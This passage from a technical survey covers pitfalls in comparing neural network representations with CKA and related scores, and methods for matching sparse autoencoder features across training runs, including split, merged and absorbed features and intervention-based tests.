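More data doesn't change the weight that CKA gives to each direction. Suppose one representation is a copy of another with some directions deleted. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$, their CKA is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda_i^2}}$$

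*Geometric Stability* (2026) tests a representation whose variances fall off in the ratio 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, .... The largest direction holds 61% of the variance but 92% of the sum of squared variances. Deleting only that direction cut CKA from 1 to 0.273. Unbiased CKA, which leaves out the diagonal, fell to 0.262, so it does not help here. The formula implies that deleting every direction except the largest would still leave a CKA of 0.96.

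Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) showed in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that this matters for what a representation can do. They took the last layer of BERT, an older language model, and deleted its principal components (perpendicular directions ranked by variance), starting with the smallest. At each step they trained a simple classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the typical difference between two BERT models trained from different seeds.

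| Score | Components deleted before it detects the change | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| nothing deleted | 0% | 80% |
| PWCCA (a weighted form of CCA) | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing by the time CKA registered a change. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeats the test on an image network, where CKA registered a change only after 99% of the components were removed.

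CKA's insensitivity to small directions can also be useful. Ding and colleagues measured how well each score tracks differences in classifier accuracy across BERT layers and seeds. CKA did best, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.91 on two tasks, compared with 0.76 and 0.83 for PWCCA. Differences between seeds probably lie largely in small directions that matter little and barely affect CKA. When the researchers varied the number of deleted components instead, CKA came last, with 0.75 against 0.86 for Procrustes distance and 0.87 for PWCCA. None of the scores reliably predicted how models trained from scratch with different seeds would perform on unusual test data.

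The same weighting makes CKA insensitive to rare SAE features. Procrustes distance is a reasonable second score to report because it depends less on high-variance directions. Recalculating CKA after removing the few largest components from both models also shows whether anything else agrees.

### Outliers

An outlier creates a high-variance direction of its own. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs at a typical distance $r$ from the average, with an effective dimension of 100. The table of dot products then has a total size of

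$$\|K\|_F \approx \frac{n r^2}{\sqrt\gamma} = 1{,}000\,r^2$$

Moving one input to a distance of $32r$ puts an entry of about $1{,}000\,r^2$ on the diagonal, so this input counts as much as the other 9,999 together. If only one of two otherwise identical models has this outlier, their CKA is about 0.71, and it falls to 0.10 if the outlier is at a distance of $100r$.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove a general version. They copy a representation, leave a share $\rho$ of its inputs (the set $S$) in place and move all the others by the same distance in the same direction. As that distance grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

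$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\text{mean of } S\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{\gamma}$$

Centring removes any shift common to all inputs, so shifting all inputs but one is equivalent to moving only that one. With the numbers above and an input of typical length, the limit is 0.001.

A shift like this needn't affect what a network does, because the next layer can ignore the direction of movement. Davari and colleagues showed this with a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They moved the representations of all the images in one class away from the others, without crossing any boundary between classes. CKA soon fell to nearly zero, though a single linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving the representation of just one image had the same effect, but only at a much greater distance.

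They also trained the network to change the CKA between its own layers while keeping its outputs the same. Its accuracy was 85.9% before this training, 85.5% after they pushed the similarity between all layers as high as possible, and 85.4% after they pushed it as low as possible. They could also make the grid of CKA scores look like a Christmas tree or a carrot. When they examined one of the altered networks, they found that training had shifted the representations of a group of images from a single class, much as in the theorem, although the training objective didn't specify this.

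Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter these distortions, and that they don't intend to cast doubt on CKA as such. But they mention one case that arises naturally. Very wide and deep image networks often have a large block of layers with high CKA to one another, which later work traced to a few dominant images. In networks up to five times the normal width, Davari and colleagues removed the block while changing accuracy by less than a percentage point.

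CKA can also drop for less contrived reasons. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports that maps from one network's layer to another's can preserve performance and still lower CKA significantly. Irrelevant noise can lower it too. According to a derivation in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), strong noise spread over many dimensions of one model limits its CKA with a clean model to roughly $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions the clean representation uses and $n$ is the number of inputs. With 10 such dimensions and 1,000 inputs, the limit is about 0.1, even though the noisy model contains everything in the clean one.

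Language models have outliers of their own. Many produce massive activations, a few extremely large values that tend to occur at the first token of a text. If each text has 128 tokens, one token in 128 is an outlier, and such a group needs far less distance than a single input to take over the score. Suppose the first tokens all lie $10r$ away from the rest in one direction, and the effective dimension of the other tokens is again 100. There are two cases:

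- If both models do this and their representations of all other tokens are unrelated, CKA is 0.98.
- If only one does it and the two models are otherwise identical, CKA is 0.13.

These figures are calculated from the CKA formula, not measured on language models, and the distances in a real model could be larger or smaller. It's easy to check for this problem. The diagonal of the centred table shows how far each input lies from the average, so a few entries much larger than the rest are a warning. Recalculating CKA without the first token of every text then shows how much the score depended on those tokens.

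### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Two pictures of a blue sky have similar pixels, and they usually remain similar after a layer of random weights. Two untrained networks can therefore represent the same inputs as similar, simply because neither has changed the inputs much.

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained image classifier. The first layers of these networks had a CKA of 0.99. The original classifier and a version fine-tuned on new images ought to be more alike, but had a CKA of 0.95. The comparison used only 20 images, so sample-size bias may also have raised both scores.

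Their remedy is to subtract the part of each table that the inputs can explain. Let $K^0$ be the table of dot products between the inputs themselves. The corrected table is

$$K - \alpha K^0, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}K^0_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}(K^0_{ij})^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the coefficient that makes the remainder as small as possible. After removing any negative eigenvalues from the corrected tables, they calculated CKA as usual. The random pair now scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

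The correction helped only in the earlier layers. Cui and colleagues compared a network trained on ImageNet with each of 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and counted how many of these pairs scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks, all of them did with corrected CKA, compared with none or 28% with ordinary CKA, depending on how the random networks were made. From the fifth block onwards, almost none did with either version. The correction may fail there, or the networks may have learned different things by that depth.

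Davari and colleagues also found high CKA between the early layers of three networks, one trained to classify CIFAR-10 images, one trained to memorise random labels for the same images, and one untrained. But the filters in those layers looked nothing alike and were not equally useful for classification.

Shuffling the inputs, as in a permutation test, doesn't solve this. It destroys the similarity that both networks inherit from the data, so the real pairing scores higher than the shuffled ones even if neither network has learned anything. Gröger and colleagues got calibrated scores of zero for unrelated random networks that received the same inputs, but those inputs were random numbers, which presumably had little similarity structure to inherit. Text and images have plenty, so they require either Cui and colleagues' correction or a baseline of untrained networks.

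For language models, a simple choice for $K^0$ would be a table with a 1 wherever two positions hold the same token and a 0 elsewhere. This would remove agreement that comes from token identity. But it might remove too much, because preserving some of the input's structure may be useful to a trained network. It therefore seems best to report the score both with and without the correction.

### Searching for the best layer

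Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. The highest of many noisy scores is too high on average. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a chance score and there are $M$ pairs of layers, the excess is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln M}$. This bound is $3.2\sigma$ for two 12-layer models ($M = 144$) and $3.9\sigma$ for two 48-layer models ($M = 2304$). Deeper models therefore look slightly more alike simply because they have more pairs of layers to compare.

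Searching across layers also makes the other distortions worse. The CKA expected by chance differs between layers because their effective dimensions differ, and taking the maximum favours the layers where it is highest. Outliers may be extreme in only a few layers, and taking the maximum will favour those layers too.

As with any search, the remedy is to repeat the layer search for every shuffle, and Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all layers at once. Choosing the pair of layers on one set of inputs and reporting its score on another takes less computation. This removes the chance inflation from the search, but not the bias from having few inputs.

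### Which convergence claims survived

Gröger and colleagues used calibration, their correction for chance, to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They kept the original set-up of 1,024 image-caption pairs and 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model. The models' widths ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs. If variance were the same in every direction, chance would give a CKA of 0.16 for the narrowest models and 0.89 for the widest, so wider models would seem to converge even if they had nothing in common.

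For each score, they calculated the correlation between the language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models:

| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The trend in CKA shrank considerably, while the trend in nearest neighbours hardly changed. A variant of CKA that depends mainly on short distances showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but not on how close they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Results for video models were similar, although only the larger models showed the trend in nearest neighbours.

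After calibration, all 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both CKA and nearest neighbours. The evidence that CKA increases as models improve became weaker, although a correlation of 0.45 remained for linear CKA. Unbiased CKA, which has no built-in bias from width, already showed a weaker trend before calibration. Its further drop to zero suggests that layer search accounted for much of the remaining trend.

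In the simple model from the start of this section, the calibration removes the bias without removing real convergence. The chance level is $\gamma/(\gamma+n)$, and rescaling a measured score so that chance becomes 0 recovers the true value exactly. For the earlier example, $(0.625 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.25$. This fits Gröger and colleagues' finding that calibrated CKA closely matched unbiased CKA in simulations.

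However, the calibration magnifies noise. When the chance score is 0.89, scores from no similarity to perfect similarity span only 0.89 to 1, so rescaling makes random errors nine times as large. Real activations probably have lower effective dimensions, which would make this problem milder. Still, 1,024 inputs are few for models this wide, and repeating the comparison with 100,000 image–caption pairs would better test whether CKA shows no convergence.

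Other work supports the claim about neighbours. In the original study, the MAE family of vision models agreed unusually poorly with other models. Bangachev and colleagues found the same for raw activations, but most of the gap disappeared when they compared the nearest neighbours of SAE codes instead. This suggests that MAE models shared more with the others than the comparison of raw activations indicated.

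Yamins and Nayebi conclude from their theorem about matching neurons that the choice of score isn't very important when the task is hard enough. But the theorem describes networks whose similarity is known exactly, so it doesn't account for the errors from estimating that similarity with 1,024 inputs.

### Which scores have the same problems

The table sorts the distortions by the error they cause in CKA. The entries for few inputs come from Gröger and colleagues' simulations. Cui and colleagues tested RSA for inherited similarity, and Chun and colleagues point out that missing dimensions also bias RSA. Most of the other entries are inferences from how each score works.

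| Distortion | Error in CKA | RSA | CCA | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few inputs for the number of dimensions | false replication | hardly affected | affected, most when the two numbers are close | hardly affected: chance is $k/(n-1)$ |
| Differences confined to low-variance directions | false replication | affected | not affected | affected |
| The same outliers in both models | false replication | affected by large groups | slightly affected | slightly affected |
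| Similarity inherited from the inputs | false replication, if the claim is about learning | affected | probably affected | probably affected |
| Search over layers | false replication | affected | affected | affected |
| Only some dimensions recorded | false failure | affected | probably affected | probably affected |
| Outliers in one model only | false failure | affected by large groups | slightly affected | slightly affected |
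| Irrelevant noise in one model | false failure | affected | less affected, given enough inputs | affected |

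## When features are split, merged or mixed between runs

One-to-one matching assumes that each run gives a concept exactly one feature. If one SAE has a feature for weekends and another has separate features for Saturday and Sunday, at least one feature has no partner, even though both SAEs represent much the same content. Matching counts every such difference in how content is divided into features as disagreement. CKA has the opposite fault, because it ignores how a dictionary divides its content.

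### Three small cases

All directions below have length one, and a match requires a cosine of at least 0.75.

| Case | Run A | Run B | Cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | weekend (0.73, 0.49, 0.49) | Saturday (0.6, 0.8, 0), Sunday (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.82 and 0.82 |
| Merge | blue (1, 0), square (0, 1) | blue square (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 and 0.60 |
| Rotated plane | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 or −0.71 |

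In the split, weekend can have only one partner, so either Saturday or Sunday is left over. Yet weekend is exactly 0.61 times the sum of the two. In the merge, blue gets a partner and square seems to be missing from run B. In the rotated plane nothing matches, although both pairs of axes span the same plane. (At the usual threshold of 0.7, both axes would match. Two perpendicular pairs of axes in one plane always have a pairing with absolute cosines of at least 0.71, but in three dimensions the best cosines can all be as low as 0.67.)

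Splitting into more pieces lowers the cosines further. If $n$ features all have a cosine of $\rho$ with one another, each has a cosine with their average direction of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

The features for Saturday and Sunday have a cosine of 0.36. If every pair among seven day features had that cosine, each feature would have a cosine of only 0.67 with their average, so none would match it even at a threshold of 0.7. Bussmann and Leask describe a real case of this kind in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*. A GPT-2 SAE with 768 features had one feature for weekdays, while an SAE with 49,152 features had separate ones for individual days. The weekday feature lay close to the mean of the individual-day features.

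The reported failure is partly real, because the run with more features separates Saturday from Sunday and the other run doesn't. The Saturday and Sunday features together reconstruct the weekend feature exactly, but the weekend feature captures only 68% of the squared length of either day's feature. A good measure should preserve this asymmetry.

A merge is geometrically the same as a split with the runs swapped, but firing patterns help to distinguish the two. The pieces of a split usually fire on different inputs, whereas the features combined in a merge can fire together, as "blue" and "square" do on a blue square.

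### Missing content or different pieces?

When a feature has no match, the other SAE may lack its content or may represent it in another form. Leask and colleagues tested this by adding a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error, a method called stitching. The error should fall if the smaller SAE lacked the content and rise if it already had it, because the reconstruction would then include the content twice.

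Bussmann and Leask give the counts for GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features:

| Best cosine with the smaller SAE | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.7 | 628 | 29 |
| above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

Of the unmatched features, 96% reduced the error, so in this pair most features without a match captured information the other SAE lacked. Adding all 657 of them cut the error by almost 10%. Cosine similarity was less reliable above the threshold, where nearly a third of features also reduced the error. One possible reason is that these SAEs penalise total activation, which makes features fire too weakly, so adding a near-duplicate can make up some of the lost activation.

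One of the unmatched features fires on "make sure". Its closest counterparts in the smaller SAE respond to words like "suggest", "surely" and "protect", with cosines of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.30. If those three directions are perpendicular, together they capture only about 30% of the feature's squared length, so the smaller SAE doesn't represent this feature as a combination of the three.

The same test would work for two seeds of equal width. It needs a control, because adding a feature also lets the SAE have more features active at once. Adding features that have random directions but fire on the same tokens as the real ones would show how much of the gain comes from the extra active features.

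For features above the threshold, Leask and colleagues link every pair with high cosine similarity and swap whole connected groups, so several features can replace one. This handles splits and merges, but it can also put two unrelated features in the same group if both are linked to a third.

### Absorption

Splitting can also change when a feature fires without changing its direction. Peng and colleagues show this for a feature that detects text beginning with "a". They expressed features of narrower SAEs as weighted sums of features from their widest SAE, and counted how often the feature fired on text with different beginnings.

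| Width | Weight on the "a" direction | Fires on "ab" | Fires on "ap" | Fires on "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.91 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 0.92 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 1 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle width, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" fire in place of the general "a" feature. They can do this because each includes some of the "a" direction. Researchers call this absorption. The letter directions in the widest SAE are nearly perpendicular, so the weights are close to cosines. Matching by direction would therefore count the "a" feature as replicated at all three widths, which would be false as a claim about when it fires.

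The general feature reappeared in the widest SAE. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the narrower SAEs use as many active features as the widest one, which suggests that it was caused by a limit on active features that was too low. Two SAEs should therefore have the same number of active features before anyone attributes a split to width.

Many features in these SAEs also do not split. About 70% of the features at width 4,096 had a match above 0.7 in every wider SAE, up to 131,072 features.

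### Rebuilding features from a few others

A direct remedy for splits and merges is to rebuild each feature of one dictionary from a few features of the other. Let $a_i$ be the decoder directions of run A, all of length one, and $b_j$ those of run B. For each $a_i$, find non-negative weights $M_{ji}$, at most $s$ of them above zero, that make the error as small as possible. The score is

$$R_s = 1 - \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\Big\|a_i - \sum_j M_{ji}\,b_j\Big\|^2$$

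When $s = 1$ and the best cosines are positive, the score is the mean squared cosine of nearest-neighbour matching. A large rise from $R_1$ to $R_2$ or $R_3$ suggests that features have been divided differently. Calculating the score in both directions is useful because the coarser dictionary is easier to rebuild.

The risk is that a flexible enough map can rebuild anything. Any 768 linearly independent directions rebuild every vector in a 768-dimensional space if the weights can have either sign. Even a few features have some success by chance, because the search chooses them from thousands. By the earlier formula for the best of $F$ random directions, each added feature captures roughly $2\ln F/d$ of what is left. For a random dictionary of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, this gives:

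| Features allowed ($s$) | Score expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 32 | 56% |

These are slight overestimates, but they show why the limit matters. A score of 60% would be strong evidence of shared content with four features, but almost no evidence with 32. Fitting the same map to a random dictionary, ideally one with the same covariance as the activations, gives the exact chance level for rescaling the score as before.

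Li applied this idea to SAEs with different seeds, writing each decoder and encoder direction in one SAE as a sparse non-negative combination of those in the other. Li then used the combinations to rebuild a table of how strongly each feature at one layer affects each feature at the next. The combinations captured 57% of the table's squared size, compared with 22% for one-to-one matching. Random combinations with equally few weights did worse than the fitted ones for every pair of runs. Only 20% of decoder directions could be fitted by a single direction from the other SAE, so most of the shared content was spread across more than one direction.

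However, the pieces often weren't active when the original feature was. For features active in the first SAE, the combinations captured 85% of the table when they could include any feature of the second SAE, but 47% when limited to its active ones. Most of the drop came from features that had narrowly missed the TopK selection. A high score on decoder directions therefore needs a separate check that the pieces are active when the original feature is.

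The second-level SAE that Leask and colleagues trained on another SAE's decoder directions is also a sparse reconstruction. It rebuilt 49,152 directions from 2,304 new ones, using about four for each, and explained 55% of the variance. Four directions from a random dictionary of the same size would explain at most about 8%. That baseline is too easy to beat, because the second SAE learned its directions from the ones it had to rebuild. A fairer baseline would be a second-level SAE trained on random directions.

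Two other checks support the result. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Reconstruction got only slightly worse when Leask and colleagues replaced the learned parts with the most similar features from an ordinary, smaller SAE and retrained the encoder.

In one study, features in wide SAEs are interpreted as compounds of simpler ones. Peng and colleagues instead write features of narrow SAEs as mixtures of features from a wide one, and conclude that the narrow SAEs' features are the compounds. They call these mixtures molecules and treat the features of the widest SAE as stand-ins for atoms. Being able to write one dictionary in terms of another doesn't show which is more basic. Fitting in both directions with the same limit on the number of features, and subtracting the score expected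 by chance from each result, would at least show which direction works better. The two studies also used different models and types of SAE, so each conclusion could be right for the SAEs it was based on.

### Many-to-many matching by optimal transport

The soft matching score of Khosla and Williams can match one feature to several, but it reduces to one-to-one matching when both decompositions have the same width, as *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) points out. Most comparisons between seeds use equal widths, so soft matching does not account for splits in those comparisons.

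Khosla and Williams mention a variant that rewards spreading the weight. With $C_{ij}$ for the cosine between features $i$ and $j$, it chooses the plan

$$P = \arg\max_{P}\;\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,C_{ij} - \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\ln P_{ij}$$

where each feature still sends and receives a fixed total. At $\varepsilon = 0$ this is soft matching. As $\varepsilon$ grows, every feature spreads its weight over the whole other dictionary, and the matched similarity $\sum P_{ij}C_{ij}$ falls towards the average of all cosines, which is a false failure. The fixed totals cause trouble too. If a feature in a dictionary of 1,000 splits into five in another of the same width, it can supply only one fifth of the weight that the five must receive, and unrelated features have to supply the rest. Removing the limit on what a feature receives brings back nearest-neighbour matching, with its shared partners.

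A more basic limitation is that transport averages the cosines of pairs and never checks whether the pieces add up to the whole. These are the scores for the three small cases, with rebuilding limited to two features and non-negative weights:

| Case | Soft matching | A rebuilt from B | B rebuilt from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Merge | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Rotated plane | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

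The rotated plane scores 0.75 because one axis in each run would need a negative weight. Allowing negative weights raises both scores to 1, but it also counts combinations that an SAE can't produce.

Optimal transport has another use, which is to compare two individual features. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, represent a feature by the tokens on which it fires most strongly, weighted by strength. The distance between features $i$ and $j$ is the lowest cost of moving one set of weights onto the other:

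$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi}\sum_{p,q}\pi_{pq}\,c(z_p, z_q)$$

Here $z_p$ and $z_q$ are the model's activations on tokens of the first and second feature, $c$ is the distance between them, and $\pi_{pq}$ is the weight moved from one to the other. Two features can be close without firing on the same token. This helps when runs divide a concept at different places, but it could also make separate features for Saturday and Sunday look the same. The method changes how similarity is measured, but Cao and colleagues still match each feature to a single nearest neighbour.

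### Comparing subspaces

The most lenient geometric measure ignores individual features and compares the subspaces that groups of them span. Let the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ be perpendicular directions of length one that span two $r$-dimensional subspaces. The singular values of $Q_A^\top Q_B$ are the cosines of the principal angles $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_r$. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, and each later one is the smallest that remains among directions perpendicular to those already used. Their mean squared cosine is a convenient score:

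$$S = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\cos^2\theta_i = \frac{\|Q_A^\top Q_B\|_F^2}{r}$$

The rotated plane scores a perfect 1, but so do any two dictionaries that span the whole space, whatever features they contain. A random $r$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space contains on average $r/d$ of any vector's squared length, so the chance level is $r/d$. This is 0.06 for a plane in 32 dimensions and 0.60 for a 460-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space. Two subspaces of the latter size share at least $2 \times 460 - 768 = 152$ dimensions. If scores are rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is still 1, a score of 0.75 for such a pair becomes 0.38.

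### Do unstable features share a region?

The chance level matters for the claim by Gerasimov and colleagues that features with a reappearance probability near zero still occupy a reproducible subspace. They measured how many dimensions a set of features uses with the effective rank. If $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the table of decoder directions and $p_k = \sigma_k/\sum_j \sigma_j$, it is

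$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

The effective rank equals $r$ when the set spreads evenly over $r$ dimensions. In GPT-2, with $d = 768$ and sets of equal size, it was 0.59 to 0.65 of $d$ for unstable features and about 0.80 for stable ones. So the unstable features are more concentrated, but they still cover most of the space. A set of 768 random directions would have an effective rank of only about $0.80d$, because a finite sample never spreads perfectly evenly. If the sets were about that size, the stable features would be as spread out as random directions, and the unstable ones would fill roughly three quarters of the space.

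To compare runs, Gerasimov and colleagues took the $r$ directions that best summarise the unstable features in run $a$ and calculated how much of the unstable features in run $s$ they capture:

$$\text{EV}^{(a\to s)}(r) = \frac{\|P^{(a)}(r)\,X^{(s)}\|_F^2}{\|X^{(s)}\|_F^2}$$

where $X^{(s)}$ is the table of decoder directions in run $s$ and $P^{(a)}(r)$ projects onto the subspace from run $a$. They report that one run's subspace approximated the others' accurately. For the real SAEs, they compared this transfer with how well each run's subspace captures its own features, but not with a random subspace, which would capture $r/d$.

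Random directions would not produce such close agreement between the two curves. For 768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best 384-dimensional subspace captures 89% of the set it came from but only 50% of an unrelated set. The agreement could still arise if SAE features of every kind concentrate in the directions where activations vary most. Stable features transferred well too, so good transfer isn't specific to unstable ones. A sharper test would check whether an equal number of run $a$'s stable features capture run $s$'s unstable features as well as run $a$'s unstable features do. If so, unstable features would not occupy a special region.

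A classifier provides some evidence that unstable features from different runs share a subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues trained it to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions, and it worked almost as well on other runs. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.73 for features that never reappeared. Since only about a tenth of features are unstable, labelling every feature unstable would score no more than about 0.2. But the classifier is linear, so it shows only that unstable features tend to point partly in the same direction in every run, not that they are different axes for one subspace.

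The best support for that explanation comes from the artificial data described earlier, where twenty true features lay in one plane and the similarity between runs did beat a random baseline. Gerasimov and colleagues also partly recovered the individual features from this data. They selected inputs on which exactly one unstable feature fired, added that feature's contribution back to the reconstruction error, and clustered the results. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the SAE's own directions were, so the data still contained evidence of the true features that the SAEs had not captured. However, the method requires knowing how many features to look for, and retraining the encoder around the recovered directions did not improve reconstruction.

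In masking experiments, Gerasimov and colleagues removed either $N$ stable features from the SAE's code or $4N$ unstable ones, using more unstable features because they fire less often and more weakly. Judging by average firing rates, the $4N$ unstable features together fire about 1.6 times as often as the $N$ stable ones. Removing the stable features nevertheless did far more damage, both to reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions when the reconstruction replaced its activations. A low match rate is therefore less serious when it comes from unstable features than when it comes from stable ones.

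When Gerasimov and colleagues built an SAE from the most reproducible features of many runs and trained it briefly, some of its features drifted towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions also help reconstruction.

### Testing small groups

Curved concepts, such as the loop of weekdays, also have several valid decompositions. Bhalla and colleagues found that sparsity determined which kind of decomposition an SAE learned from artificial data with such concepts. When about four features were active, a compact group spanned each concept. When fewer were active, each concept was split across unrelated groups, and when more were active, many redundant features fired at once. SAEs trained on language models mostly learned a fragmented mixture.

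They also prove that an ideal sparse decoder recovers the subspace of a $k$-dimensional concept under certain conditions, including that no two features have an absolute cosine above $1/(2k-1)$. This limit is 0.33 for two dimensions and 0.2 for three. A random dictionary of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions already contains pairs at about 0.21, so at that size the theorem can't guarantee recovery of concepts with more than two dimensions.

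If instability comes from many small planes and curves, pooling all unstable features into one region of several hundred dimensions hides it. Comparing small groups, where $r/d$ is very small, would work better. Bhalla and colleagues find groups by looking at which features tend to fire together or avoid firing together, and they warn that similar directions alone may not reveal these groups. One could choose the groups in run A, then search run B for the group of the same size that spans the most similar subspace. Repeating the search with random directions in place of run B's features would give the chance level.

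## Testing whether matched features do the same work

A match in direction or firing pattern is only indirect evidence that two features play the same role in a model. More direct evidence comes from interventions, in which a researcher removes, swaps or adds a feature and measures how the model's output changes. A strict test can still reject features that play the same role, and a loose one can accept features that have nothing in common.

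### Why a match doesn't settle the question

Suppose two features, $d = (1, 0)$ and $d' = (0.7, 0.71)$, have a cosine of 0.7, and the later layers score some next token by taking the dot product of the activation with $r = (0.6, -0.8)$. Adding one unit of $d$ raises that score by 0.6, while adding one unit of $d'$ changes it by $0.42 - 0.57 = -0.15$. The features count as a match at the usual threshold, but they have opposite effects on this token's score.

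Even when two features have a decoder cosine close to 1, they may fire on different inputs, because the decoder doesn't determine when a feature fires. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network that squeezes 32 known features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. A TopK SAE with four active features had a match for all 22, with absolute cosines above 0.9. Two of these matches never fired on 500 inputs containing the true feature, despite absolute cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998. The toy network had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions. For each pair, the SAE had learned a single feature that fired for only one member. The signed cosines of the two matches that never fired were close to −1, so checking the sign would have exposed them.

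Bal's headline figure, that up to 77% of recovered features never fire, is less reliable. It comes from a deliberately poor SAE in which 17 of 22 best matches never fired, but Bal reports a cosine above 0.9 for only one of those 17. In a rerun, three of the 18 matches above that threshold never fired.

A low cosine similarity between two features doesn't rule out a causal link either. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026), which traces features from layer to layer, points out that two features can each have a low cosine similarity with a later feature and still activate it together.

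### Four tests

Every test below needs two controls. One is a random feature that fires about as often and as strongly as the partner, which shows what any similar intervention would do. The other is the second-best match. If it does as well as the partner, the test has identified a family of related features rather than a specific counterpart.

| Test | What counts as agreement | What it can miss |
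|---|---|---|
| Remove each feature | the changes in output correlate much more than with either control | effects at positions outside the measurement |
| Swap one for the other | the partner makes up most of the damage from removal, and the controls don't | different outputs with the same loss |
| Steer with each | equal pushes change the output in the same way | whether the feature ever fires |
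| Explain each | a description of one predicts where the other fires | what either feature does to the output |

The removal test, usually called ablation, has four steps:

1. Choose held-out tokens on which at least one of the two features fires.
2. Subtract the contribution $f_i(x)\,d_i$ of one feature from the model's activation and run the later layers as usual.
3. Record the change in the log-probability of every possible next token, then repeat steps 2 and 3 for the partner.
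4. Correlate the two sets of changes, weighting each next token by its original probability.

Subtracting from the activation rather than from an SAE's reconstruction keeps the two SAEs' reconstruction errors out of the comparison. The weighting deals with cases like the "pone" features, whose effects disagreed mainly on tokens that were already implausible.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) gives a good example of a random control. It selected features that seemed to help a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. In one case, removing nine of them cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine random features that fired about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average, so most of the drop was specific to the selected features.

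A feature that recurs across seeds doesn't necessarily have a task-specific effect. Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, compared a language model with a version trained further on mathematics, using crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on the activations of two models at once. The features most specific to one model passed a reproducibility check across seeds. But in 100 paired ablations, removing them had no detectable task-specific effect beyond that of removing random features of similar magnitude. A sample of 100 could miss a small effect, but the result shows why a study should test reproducibility and importance separately.

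It also matters where a feature's effect is measured, because a feature can store information that the model uses only several tokens later. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) therefore compares a feature's effect on the immediate prediction with its effect on later ones. Its six SAEs share a seed so that features with the same index correspond. The paper treats the instability it finds as a lower bound on what SAEs with different seeds would show.

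Swapping is simple when both SAEs describe the same layer, because they share coordinates. If $g_j(x)$ is how strongly the partner fires, the new activation is

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\,d_i + g_j(x)\,d'_j$$

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Let $L$ be the loss of the unmodified model, $L_{\text{remove}}$ the loss without feature $i$, and $L_{\text{swap}}$ the loss after the swap. A useful score is

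$$\frac{L_{\text{remove}} - L_{\text{swap}}}{L_{\text{remove}} - L}$$

It is 1 if the partner fully replaces the feature and 0 if the swap is no better than removal. Suppose the loss is 3.000 normally and 3.010 after removal:

| Replacement | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| partner | 3.002 | 0.8 |
| second-best match | 3.006 | 0.4 |
| random feature | 3.011 | −0.1 |

All of these losses are within 0.4% of the original, so the claim that swapping "barely changed the loss" would hold even for the random feature. When removing a feature has almost no effect, the score is mostly noise, and swapping a group of matched features together helps.

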